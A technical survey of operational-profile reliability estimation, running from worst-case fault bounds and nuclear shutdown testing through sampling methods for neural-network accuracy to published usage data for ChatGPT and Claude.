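Engineers don't usually know where the failures are, so they need a measure that depends only on the ratios. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), the average squared ratio controls the variance whenever the quantity being weighted cannot exceed a fixed limit, as is true of φ. Dividing n by that average gives the effective sample size, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) describes as the number of ordinary samples that would be equally useful. In the example, the average squared ratio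 is 0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99 = 4.65, so the effective sample size is about 646. The true equivalent could be from 150 to about 3,700, depending on which classes contain the failures.

If no test failed, the weighted estimate is zero whatever the ratios are. For highly reliable software, engineers therefore need an upper bound.

### A worst case based on the number of faults

In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) explain a bound they derived in earlier work. The bound requires only the initial number of faults in the program, N, and the length of testing, T.

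Consider a fault that causes λ failures per hour. Programmers remove it as soon as it causes a failure, so it survives T hours of testing with probability e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure intensity after testing is

λ e^(−λT).

A fault with a high λ will probably be gone by then, and a fault with a low λ will do little harm. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). If no two faults cause the same failure, N faults together contribute at most

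N / (eT).

A program that starts with ten faults therefore has an expected failure intensity of at most 0.0037 per hour after 1,000 hours of testing, or about one failure every 270 hours. The bound applies to the average over many such programs. If a program's only fault has the worst possible rate, there is a 37% chance that the fault survives testing. The program then fails 2.7 times as often as the bound for one fault, but it never fails if testing has removed the fault.

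The bound also assumes that repairs are perfect and that the profile stays the same. If programmers need to see a fault cause d failures before they can correct it, the bound is d times as high. The hardest input to justify is usually N, which engineers have to estimate by some other method.

The worst case is rather unlikely because it requires all N faults to have a rate of exactly 1/T, and the rates in Adams's IBM data differed by a factor of about 3,000. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic bound in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve.

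### Rescaling by the code that runs

Bishop's 2002 paper on rescaling describes a commercial telephone switch whose reliability suddenly dropped after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suggests that the switch may have been moving from field trials to full operation. The bound N/(eT) does not allow for such a change, so Bishop extended it to account for which parts of the code run more often in the new use.

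Divide the program into segments, each a block of code that always runs from beginning to end. Segment j has L(j) of the program's L lines. It runs q(j) times per test on average, and q′(j) times per run in the new use. Bishop assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. The bound then increases by a factor of

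S = Σ (L(j)/L) × q′(j)/q(j).

Here S is an average of the ratios, weighted by length, because the faults could be anywhere in the code. In the ratio rule, S is the largest ratio, because all the failures could be in one class.

Bishop's simplest example has an opening segment that always runs, followed by one of two branches. All three segments have ten lines. If the tests use one branch 99% of the time and the other 1%, and the new use splits evenly, then

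S = (1 + 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01) / 3 = 17.2.

The earlier bound of one failure every 270 hours would become one every 16 hours. But if the tests split evenly and the new use splits 99% to 1%, S = (1 + 1.98 + 0.02)/3 = 1, so the bound does not change.

An even split is a "fair" test profile for this program. A test profile is fair if it uses each branch in proportion to its amount of code, such as 75% and 25% for branches of 30 and 10 lines. Shifting use from one branch to the other then raises one term of the sum by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so the bound is the same for every profile.

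Real programs seldom allow perfectly fair testing. If a loop can run more times in the new use than it did in the tests, the code inside it can raise S above 1. Decisions may also depend on each other. For example, testers cannot make "a is greater than 10" true half the time and "a is greater than 20" true 90% of the time.

For an unfair test profile, engineers can still find a bound that holds for any new use by replacing q′(j) with the largest number of times segment j can run. This works only if every loop has a limit. Code that no test has run would make S infinite, so Bishop sets its q(j) to 1/(eT), which amounts to assuming that any fault there causes a failure every time the code runs. The result is finite because the bound already limits the number of faults, and untested code is likely to contain only its share of them.

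Bishop tried the method on a reactor shutdown program with 12 known faults, using three ways of choosing the input values. The table shows the factor S for each combination of testing and use.

| Values used in testing | Use: evenly spread | Use: mostly extreme | Use: mostly central | Limit for any use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1 | 1.21 | 0.90 | 6.6 |
| Mostly extreme | 3.20 | 1 | 6.17 | 10.0 |
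| Mostly central | 115 | 346 | 1 | 1,059 |

Central values are probably the most realistic for a reactor in normal operation, but testing with them gives by far the least protection against a change in use. Much of the code checks for values near the ends of the range, and tests with central values hardly run it. Tests that slightly favoured extreme values did best, with a limit of 5.0. Bishop used the measured failure rates of the 12 faults to calculate the effect of switching between central and evenly spread values, and the results stayed within the rescaled bounds. So did results for antenna software with 28 known faults. The antenna program had no limit for arbitrary use, because it contained routines that could call themselves any number of times.

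The evidence comes from only two programs, and Bishop acknowledges an obvious objection to the assumption that failures are proportional to execution. As with Nelson's logic paths, the same code may run equally often in two uses but receive values that make it fail in only one of them. The conversion that failed on Ariane 5 also ran on Ariane 4, so comparing how often the code ran would have given no warning. Bishop recommended adding tests of the code that realistic tests rarely reach, rather than replacing realistic tests with fair ones.

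### Nuclear protection systems

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) returns to classes of demands, and its method needs no estimate of the number of faults. The main application is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software for Sizewell B, for example, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. Each class of demand is a kind of incident at the plant. Engineers can decide how many incidents of each kind to simulate, but may be very unsure how often each kind will occur in operation.

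Suppose the program passes nₖ tests in each class k. The probability of passing them all is approximately e^(−Σ nₖθₖ). For a confidence level of 1 − α, engineers have to consider every set of failure probabilities that would give at least a chance α of this result. These sets satisfy

Σ nₖθₖ ≤ ln(1/α),

where the right-hand side is about 3 for 95% confidence. This works like a budget. Raising θₖ uses up nₖ units of the budget and adds w′ₖ to the overall failure probability in the new use. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the class with the largest w′ₖ/nₖ, which gives

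p′ ≤ ln(1/α) × max (w′ₖ/nₖ).

This is the ratio rule with each class's share of the tests in place of its share of the old use. The tests no longer have to come from a profile of actual use.

The formula also shows which tests still count. In the earlier example, S is 20, so 3,000/20 = 150 tests count. To match the new mix of 20% and 80%, these are all 30 tests in the class whose share grew and 120 of the others. In 1992, Keith Miller and colleagues had suggested discarding the surplus tests, and Bishop and Povyakalo's derivation justifies doing so.

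They also criticise a formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger, which in effect divides ln(1/α) by the effective sample size. For the 3,000 tests it would give 3/646, or 0.0046, less than a quarter of the 0.019 that the 30 relevant successes can support. An effective sample size is a reasonable summary when failures could be anywhere, but a safety bound has to allow for every failure being in the class with the fewest tests.

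In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a program passes 3,000 tests, split into five classes of 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500. If use matches these proportions, the 95% bound is 0.001. They then suppose that any class's share of use could be up to ten percentage points higher than expected. The worst case is the class with six tests, whose share would rise from 0.2% to 10.2%, so S is 51 and the formula gives a bound of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, as the formula is an approximation that is less accurate when a class has very few tests.

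| Tests | Total | Bound if use matches expectations | Worst bound if a share rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.040 |
| 300 more in the smallest class | 3,300 | 0.0010 | 0.0023 |
| 300 more in every class | 4,500 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |

Adding 10% more tests, all in the neglected class, removes most of the sensitivity. Protecting the original bound completely takes 50% more tests. If the engineers knew nothing about the new profile, they would need about 3,000 tests in each class, or 15,000 altogether, to claim a bound of 0.001 for every possible mix of the five classes.

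### When the profile itself is uncertain

Extra tests protect against a profile that could lie anywhere within some range. But engineers often have evidence, such as a short log of use, that some parts of the range are more likely than others. In 2020 Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo published a model that treats both the profile and the failure probabilities as uncertain. The model is for service-based software, in which programs call each other to get work done. Popov explains it and applies it to vehicles in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025).

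The model describes the profile by a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. It has one number aₖ for each class, and the expected share of class k is aₖ divided by the total, A. Each class's failure probability has a Beta distribution with two numbers, αₖ and βₖ, and its expected value is αₖ/(αₖ + βₖ). After mₖ demands in class k with fₖ failures, engineers update the two parts separately:

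aₖ becomes aₖ + mₖ; αₖ becomes αₖ + fₖ; βₖ becomes βₖ + mₖ − fₖ.

The profile depends on how many demands of each class arrive, whether or not the software fails on them. If the profile and the classes' failure probabilities are independent, the overall expected failure probability is the sum of each class's expected share of demands times its expected failure probability. The full calculation also gives a distribution around that figure, so engineers can see how likely it is that the true value is much higher.

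Popov's example uses invented accident rates for five kinds of driving conditions. Five vehicles drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, but far more of those miles than expected are in the most dangerous conditions.

| Driving conditions | Expected share before / after | Expected accidents per 1,000 miles before / after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 22.8% | 6.6 / 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% / 22.2% | 2.5 / 2.2 |
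| 3 | 40% / 24.8% | 1.3 / 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% / 17.7% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% / 12.5% | 2.5 / 2.1 |
| All conditions | 100% / 100% | 2.29 / 2.45 |

Every class looks safer after the drive, but the overall figure is 7% worse. With the original shares, it would have fallen to 1.95. Popov contrasts this with models that use a single accident probability for all miles, whose predictions always become more optimistic after a period without accidents.

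The increase depends on how little the engineers claimed to know about the profile. The prior numbers aₖ add up to 100, so they carry as much weight as a log of 100 miles, and the 500 new miles outweigh them. If the same shares had come from 10,000 logged miles, the expected rate would have fallen to 1.98. The new miles must also represent future use. A company that deliberately tests its cars on difficult roads learns about accident rates on those roads, but it should not update the profile as if its customers drove the same way.

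Popov also assumes that results in one class give no information about the others. This is doubtful if one fault can cause accidents in several kinds of conditions. But using a single accident probability for all miles is the opposite extreme, because it treats a mile on an empty motorway as equal evidence about driving in a snowy city to a mile driven there. Popov suggests modelling partial dependence between classes, but leaves open how engineers would decide how strong it is.

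Because the two updates are separate, they can use different data. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes learning the accident rates from a whole fleet and the profile from each vehicle's own journeys. In the example above, one vehicle drove 45 of its 100 miles in the most dangerous conditions and another drove seven. Combining the fleet's rates with each vehicle's own miles gives an expected figure of about 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles for the first vehicle and 1.9 for the second. The manufacturer could then warn or recall only the vehicles whose use makes them too dangerous.

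Engineers who don't want to choose the numbers aₖ can fix only their total, s, and consider every way of dividing it among the classes. As *More Agents, More Reliable?* explains, the expected share of a class with mₖ out of M logged demands then lies between mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s). With 20 out of 100 demands and s = 2, the range is 19.6% to 21.6%. This range accounts only for the choice of prior. The share in a random log of 100 demands also has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the true share could easily lie outside the range.

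Sometimes engineers cannot put figures on the shares but have reason to think that the new use is easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They assume 90% confidence that its failure probability is no higher in summer than in winter, then calculate the lowest confidence in its safety that is consistent with this and their other stated beliefs. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because no amount of it removes the 10% doubt about whether summer is really easier.

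## Operational profiles for image classifiers, 2019 to 2024

The failure probability of a neural network that classifies images depends on the profile, even though every demand is an image to label, because the network mislabels some kinds of image more often than others. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester will measure an accuracy of 94% with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's accuracy on cats and dogs photographed there at random will be 90.7%. Either test could have produced this figure if the tester had weighted the accuracy for each animal by its share in Germany, a method Brown and Lipow used in the 1970s.

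### How a trained network differs from an ordinary program

A training algorithm adjusts a network's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the network labels most of a set of example images correctly. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, testers have no list of operations from which to form classes. They can't form classes from the code either. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* that a network has no branches or execution paths that would suggest which inputs behave alike.

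Testers cannot follow Nelson's suggestion to divide up the range of each input variable, because an image has too many variables. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784, one for each pixel, and splitting the range of each in two would produce about 10²³⁶ classes.

Failing inputs are also distributed differently for image classifiers than for the programs that Bishop, Ammann and Knight studied, where they formed solid patches. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can change a network's label, so failing images can lie scattered among correct ones. Researchers call an image that fails after such a change an adversarial example. In a well-known case, a network labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon.

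When a network mislabels an image, developers have to retrain it because they cannot find and correct a faulty line of code. Retraining may also change the network's answers to other images. Errors can still have common causes. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on groups of similar errors. Accuracy on other members of the same group rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on average, depending on the data set, while accuracy on different groups rose by 16 to 32 points. A group of errors therefore behaves somewhat like a fault, although retraining on one group also corrects some errors in others.

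Finally, the oracle is usually a person who labels the images, and labelling can be expensive. Li and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to know how well a foreign supplier's network would detect tumours in its own patients. The hospital can collect scans easily, but it may need a biopsy to learn whether a tumour is malignant. Such a hospital has plenty of data on use and few test results, the reverse of what Musa's planners often had.

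### Dividing the input space into cells

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) adapted the weighted sum over classes to neural networks. They explained their method with a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to label points in a square with sides of length 1. The labels might stand for red and green traffic lights.

The first step is to divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same label. Zhao and colleagues estimated a safe size from the smallest distance between points with different labels. This gave 0.004013, so they chose cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

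They then estimated each cell's share of use by kernel density estimation, which needs no labels. The technique replaces each observed point with a smooth hill and adds the hills together. The height of the resulting surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates the probability that the next demand falls in that cell.

The third step is to estimate how often the network errs within each cell. If a cell contains a labelled point, the method treats that point's label as correct for the whole cell. It draws random points from the cell and counts how many the network labels differently. If a cell contains points with different labels, the method assumes that the network always fails there. If a cell is empty, the method treats the network's most frequent label there as correct.

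The last step is the familiar sum p = Σ wₖθₖ, where wₖ is now a cell's share of use and θₖ is the network's failure probability within it. Both are estimates, so Zhao and colleagues also calculate the variance of the result. If all the estimates are independent, it is

Var(p) = Σ [θₖ² Var(wₖ) + wₖ² Var(θₖ) + Var(wₖ) Var(θₖ)].

They applied the method to the Siemens points, two other artificial sets of points and two standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

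| Data | Error rate on test set | Average error rate of cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The last two columns differ only because of the profile. Most errors on the Siemens points occur near the boundary between the two labels, where demands are also most common, so weighting by use raises the error rate. For MNIST, weighting reduces it by about two thirds. The image figures are higher than the test error because they include results on slightly altered images, which the networks classified poorly.

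The gap between the test error and the weighted figure for the sparse points is harder to accept, because the method assumes that the data come from the profile. If the test points do too, their error rate is already an unbiased estimate of p, yet it is almost ten times the method's figure. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the networks' resistance to small changes. The rule for empty cells probably also contributes. If the network mislabels every point in an empty cell, its wrong label wins the vote and the method counts the cell as perfect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unsafe in regions where the network does worse than random guessing.

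The confidence limits also look too narrow. For the Siemens points, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. That limit equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the published variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a limit of about 0.9%.

### Density estimation in high dimensions

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method cannot work directly on whole images. Zhao and colleagues trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the digits and 16 for the photographs) from which it could roughly rebuild the original. They then estimated the profile in this smaller space.

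Even in eight dimensions, the data are sparse. Ten intervals in each dimension would make 100 million cells, so the 60,000 MNIST training images would average 0.0006 per cell. The estimate for most cells depends on how widely the hills spread around the observed images. Hills that are too narrow give almost no probability to images unlike those already seen, while hills that are too wide make the profile include images that nobody will send. In several dimensions, the analyst has to choose the width in every direction, and calculating the density at one point can require comparing it with many stored images. Zhao and colleagues list constructing an accurate profile in a high-dimensional space as an unsolved problem.

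Compression does not make the search for errors easier, because the small changes that cause them have to be tested in the original pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested only the cells with the largest estimated shares of use, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. On a single machine, this would take about 20 hours for MNIST, at 0.43 seconds per cell, and 43 hours for CIFAR10, at 6.74 seconds per cell. They gave no confidence limits for either collection. They suggest, as one cautious option, testing cells that cover 99% of use and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. But this adds one percentage point to the estimated failure probability, which could therefore never be below 1%.

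Developers usually train networks on similar numbers of images from each class, regardless of how often users will send images of that class, so the training data may not represent the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile from unlabelled records of earlier use or from simulations instead.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extended the method and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot. They randomly sampled small regions around collected images, instead of the most-used cells, and weighted each region by its estimated share of use. If the images were already drawn from the operational profile, this counts use twice. A kind of image nine times as common as another supplies nine times as many regions, each with nine times the weight,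 so it has 81 times the influence.

The ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Training its network to resist small changes reduced the network's average precision (a measure of how well it detects objects) from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make a network less reliable overall.

### Operational adversarial examples

Much testing of neural networks consists of searching for adversarial examples. But an error on an image that users never send adds nothing to the failure probability, and correcting an error on an image they rarely send reduces it only slightly, as Adams's data showed for ordinary programs.

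In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed looking for "operational adversarial examples", which have a relatively high chance of occurring in use. A realistic image may have no such chance. For example, a robot that works only in a warehouse will never photograph a road sign in thick fog.

The proposed method is a cycle of five steps. Testers first estimate the profile, then choose starting images that are common in use and likely to cause errors. They look for small, natural-looking changes to each image that make the network fail. They then retrain the network on these failures and estimate its reliability again, repeating the cycle until the reliability is good enough. To avoid wasting tests, they change the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error.

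This was a research plan with no experiments. It excluded deliberate attacks because Zhao and colleagues thought an attacker's behaviour was too hard to describe with a probability distribution.

### Estimating accuracy from a small labelled sample

A simpler approach is to collect unlabelled images from actual use, label a few and estimate the network's accuracy from those. The collection serves as the profile, so nobody has to estimate a density. With n randomly chosen images and a true accuracy of a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 90% and 100 labels, that is three percentage points. Researchers have tried to reduce this error by using information the network produces about the images before anyone labels them.

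Li and colleagues first divided the images into three groups by the network's confidence in its answers and took more than a proportional share from the less confident groups. When the network suited the images, the variance of the estimate was 20% to 38% of that from random sampling. They then trained networks on deliberately corrupted data, for example with the labels for 0 and 8 exchanged. These networks suited the images badly, which is the problem the hospital wants to detect. Because they were often confident when they were wrong, the variance rose to between 2.9 and 3.8 times that of random sampling.

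Their preferred method uses the last set of numbers that the network calculates before it chooses a label. They divide the range of each number into 20 sections and look for a sample that fills the sections in the same proportions as the whole collection. If P(z) is the share of all images in section z and T(z) the share of the sample, they minimise the average over all the numbers of

−Σ P(z) log T(z),

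which is smallest when the two sets of shares match. The algorithm starts with 30 random images and adds five at a time, each time choosing the best of 300 random groups.

In 20 experiments, mostly with 35 to 180 labels, the method's variance averaged between 38% and 71% of that from random sampling, so it needed roughly half as many labels for the same precision. For one network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, 180 labels gave a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for random sampling.

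If a network is accurate, a sample that matches real use contains few errors, so developers learn little from it. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, a method that selects most images by signs of likely error, such as low confidence or a large distance from the training data. With probability 0.2, it selects an image at random instead, in case the signs are misleading. It then corrects the accuracy estimate for the deliberate search for errors.

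The correction is a form of importance weighting. Suppose the collection has N images, and the algorithm had a probability qᵢ of choosing image i next. Let yᵢ be 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate at that step is

(errors already found + yᵢ/qᵢ) / N,

and the final estimate is the average over all steps. If the algorithm had one chance in 1,000 of choosing a suspicious image, an error on it counts as 1,000 errors. An image that arouses little suspicion may have only a fifth of the chance it would have in a random sample, so an error on it can count five times as much. With 200 labels, one such error can raise the estimated error rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in a random sample.

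Guerriero and colleagues tested four variants on five combinations of network and data, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The table compares random sampling with two of these variants, one that uses only confidence and one that combines confidence with distance from the training data. CIFAR100 is similar to CIFAR10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and data | True accuracy | Errors found: random / confidence / combined | Squared error relative to random: confidence / combined |
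|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 99.05% | 1.9 / 44.6 / 11.9 | 1.2 / 0.13 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 98.68% | 2.8 / 65.1 / 24.1 | 1.6 / 0.06 |
| CN12, CIFAR10 | 80.66% | 37.9 / 106.1 / 70.8 | 1.6 / 0.36 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 93.59% | 12.6 / 85.0 / 24.9 | 7.2 / 2.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR100 | 70.48% | 57.3 / 131.2 / 108.7 | 3.3 / 1.5 |

The variant that found the most errors gave less precise estimates than random sampling in all five cases. The combined variant was much more precise than random sampling in three cases and less precise in two. According to the abstract, the method finds 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing methods, but in two of the five cases even the best variant found only about two to three times as many.

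*DeepSample*, a comparison of sampling methods for networks, traces this work to adaptive testing of ordinary software, in which testers use earlier results to choose the next class to test. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) uses the labelled images both to assess the network and to improve it. Developers then need a new estimate of its accuracy.

### Later evidence, 2025 and 2026

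Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing images, texts and Android apps to label, using samples of 50 to 200. In 22 tests on classifiers, random sampling had the lowest average error, 1.97 percentage points. Li's method averaged about 3.3, although it did best when only the mix of classes had changed. In eight tests on networks that predict steering angles from road images, random sampling averaged 1.6 points and Li's method 10.0.

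This conflicts with Li's results, which included steering networks and images from the same driving collection. The two groups measured accuracy slightly differently. Zhang and colleagues also appear to have drawn only one sample of each size, whereas Li and colleagues repeated most of their experiments 50 times. It is therefore unclear which result is more typical, but halving the number of labels is not guaranteed.

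DeepEST had an average error of 22.68 points on classifiers, but the test was not fair because Zhang and colleagues used the accuracy on the selected sample as the estimate, without DeepEST's correction. In one test, the network got about 30% of the selected images wrong, compared with 5% of the whole collection. The reported error of 25.6 points is roughly the difference between these two rates.

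*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe. Only some of the findings from image networks held for these models. Signs of uncertainty still helped to find errors early, but the networks' internal numbers were more dependable for estimating accuracy. The best method varied with the task and model.

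*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stops labelling when the expected rate of finding new faults falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a fault. If a label costs $2 and finding a fault is worth $40, testing stops when fewer than one label in 20 is likely to reveal a new fault. In the paper's experiments, this rule found 65% to 84% of the faults with 9% to 31% of the labelling budget. The rule is for debug testing, so it does not indicate how accurate the network will be in use.

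For vehicles, engineers often start from an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the system has to work. Zhao points out that a reliability estimate also needs the probabilities of those conditions. Wiesbrock's method supplies these probabilities for a system that detects obstacles on railway tracks. Experts describe the possible tracks, signals, weather and objects, then state how common each is and how they depend on each other. For instance, skiers are unlikely in a hot, dry region. A computer combines these statements into a single probability model and draws test cases from it.

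Unlike the cell method, this gives engineers classes they can read and dispute, much as Musa's did. It also brings back the problem of making each class homogeneous. Wiesbrock recommends dividing each class until the network is about equally likely to fail on any case within it, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources.

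## One language model in many uses: what is known about the profile, 2023 to 2026

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its inputs, whereas Wiesbrock's experts could at least list the kinds of object that appear beside a railway line. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰ different messages just ten items long. Many language models are also foundation models, general models that many developers build into products with different uses, so a school's tutoring service and a bank's billing assistant may send demands to the same model.

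Some researchers conclude that AI agents built on language models have no usable operational profile. Zhao thinks a profile can still work if it records how often users make each kind of request and treats the exact wording separately. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which one model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points with the format of the prompt, although the meaning stayed the same. Two groups who ask for the same things in different formats could therefore see very different failure rates.

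### What people ask ChatGPT to do

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and a Harvard economist published *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news account of the study, the researchers randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans. The language model GPT-5 then classified the messages, for example by topic and by whether they were for work. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* calls these the most comprehensive data on how groups of people use ChatGPT and notes that they fit the idea of an operational profile.

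*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, gives the share of ChatGPT messages by type of use in June 2025. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, made up 29% of messages. Writing made up 24%, down from 36%, and seeking information also made up 24%, up from 14%. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming.

A tester who kept using the earlier shares would have assigned at least 12% of use to the wrong class. If a model failed on 2% of writing requests, 6% of requests for information and 4% of everything else, the change in use alone would have raised its overall failure probability from 3.56% to 4.00%, an increase of about an eighth.

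With so many messages, the random sampling error in the programming share is only about 0.02 percentage points. Classifier errors could matter much more. If the classifier recognised 90% of programming messages but also labelled 2% of other messages as programming, a true share of 4.2% would appear as 5.7%. This problem affects rare classes most, because even a small fraction of the other messages can outnumber the messages that belong to the class.

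A sample of messages also gives long conversations more weight than a sample of conversations would. If 90% of conversations have two messages and 10% have 40, the long ones contain 69% of all messages. Anyone estimating how often whole conversations fail would have to correct for this.

### How use changes after release

OpenAI now updates its figures through a series called Signals. The newest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It records the topics of messages and whether people are asking for information, having ChatGPT do something, or expressing views and feelings.

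New features can change the mix of uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages about making, analysing or finding multimedia has risen to 7.8% since the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. In Brazil and Colombia it is over 10%. Multimedia use had been growing throughout the year, so the new feature may not explain the whole increase.

Individual users also change how they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a 0.1% sample of people who opened accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and sorts their messages into 53 categories. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data end in May 2026, so the six-month figures can describe only people who joined by about the end of November.

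The second figure is weaker evidence of changing habits than it seems, because a count of everything someone has ever tried cannot fall. Someone who makes one request a month, chosen at random from four equally likely kinds, will have tried 3.3 kinds on average after six months, up from one after the first month, even though their profile has not changed.

People also adjust their use to what a model does well. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used to test AI models on a basic chart-making task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they dropped the task once Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

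This kind of adjustment makes failure rates from real use hard to interpret. Suppose a model fails on 5% of charts and 40% of research plans. If staff start by requesting equal numbers of each and later request nine charts for every plan, the failure rate will fall from 22.5% to 8.5%, even though the model is no better at either task. The rate could also rise if success encourages people to try more difficult tasks.

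Anthropic studies its users with a tool called Clio. To protect privacy, Clio has a language model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries, and reports only on groups that are large enough. The first edition of the company's Economic Index, in February 2025, put 37% of conversations with Claude under computing and mathematical work. This isn't directly comparable with the 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT, which is a share of messages rather than conversations and uses different categories. But the gap is so large that a failure rate measured on one company's mix of uses would probably be wrong for the other's.

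Products built on a model can shift its use further. In September 2025 Anthropic published figures for businesses that connect their own software to Claude. These businesses delegated tasks to the model with little back-and-forth in about 77% of their use, compared with about half of use on Claude's own site.

### Which of Musa's levels the data fill

Musa's planners started with customers and worked down to operations. OpenAI's figures on individual plans provide a lot of information about the upper levels but very little about operations.

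| Musa's level | What the figures provide | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Countries and individual plans | Companies that build products on the models |
| Users | Self-reported ages, likely gender from first names, work or private use | Expertise, and the users of other companies' products |
| System modes | Asking, doing or expressing | Use by automated agents |
| Functions | Broad topics and work activities | Narrow tasks, such as settling a billing dispute |
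| Operations | Nothing | Classes fine enough to have a single failure probability |

The figures also tend to describe only one or two features of use at a time, as an implicit profile does. A developer in Brazil who assumed that the worldwide share of multimedia messages applied there would underestimate the local share by more than a fifth. The published tables can correct that error, but they would not help a developer whose customers are, for example, Brazilian pensioners using ChatGPT for work.

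The figures for individuals exclude enterprise and education products and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate use for work and education, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges. The effect could be large. If there were as many excluded messages as included ones, and half of the excluded messages were about programming, programming's share of all messages would be 27% instead of about 4%. OpenAI publishes separate figures for organisations, but combining the two sets requires knowing how much of all use each represents.

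Agents make it difficult even to count demands. A programmer may ask an agent to repair one fault, and the agent may call the model 200 times. This counts as one demand if the system boundary includes the agent, but as 200 if it includes only the model. In the second case, a few heavy users of agents could dominate a profile that is supposed to describe all users.

Privacy rules remove some of the detail that a reliability estimate needs. OpenAI publishes regional figures only where enough people use ChatGPT to meet its privacy thresholds. Zhao adds that companies' records may contain few examples of important tasks, and that users who leave feedback are not a random sample. Outsiders can sometimes collect their own data. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an Epoch tool for exploring ChatGPT use, based on metadata from 8.3 million messages.

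A partial profile is possible even for a model that accepts any text. OpenAI can use it to decide which broad topics deserve the most testing. But calculating a failure probability also requires knowing how often the model fails in each class, which the usage studies do not measure.

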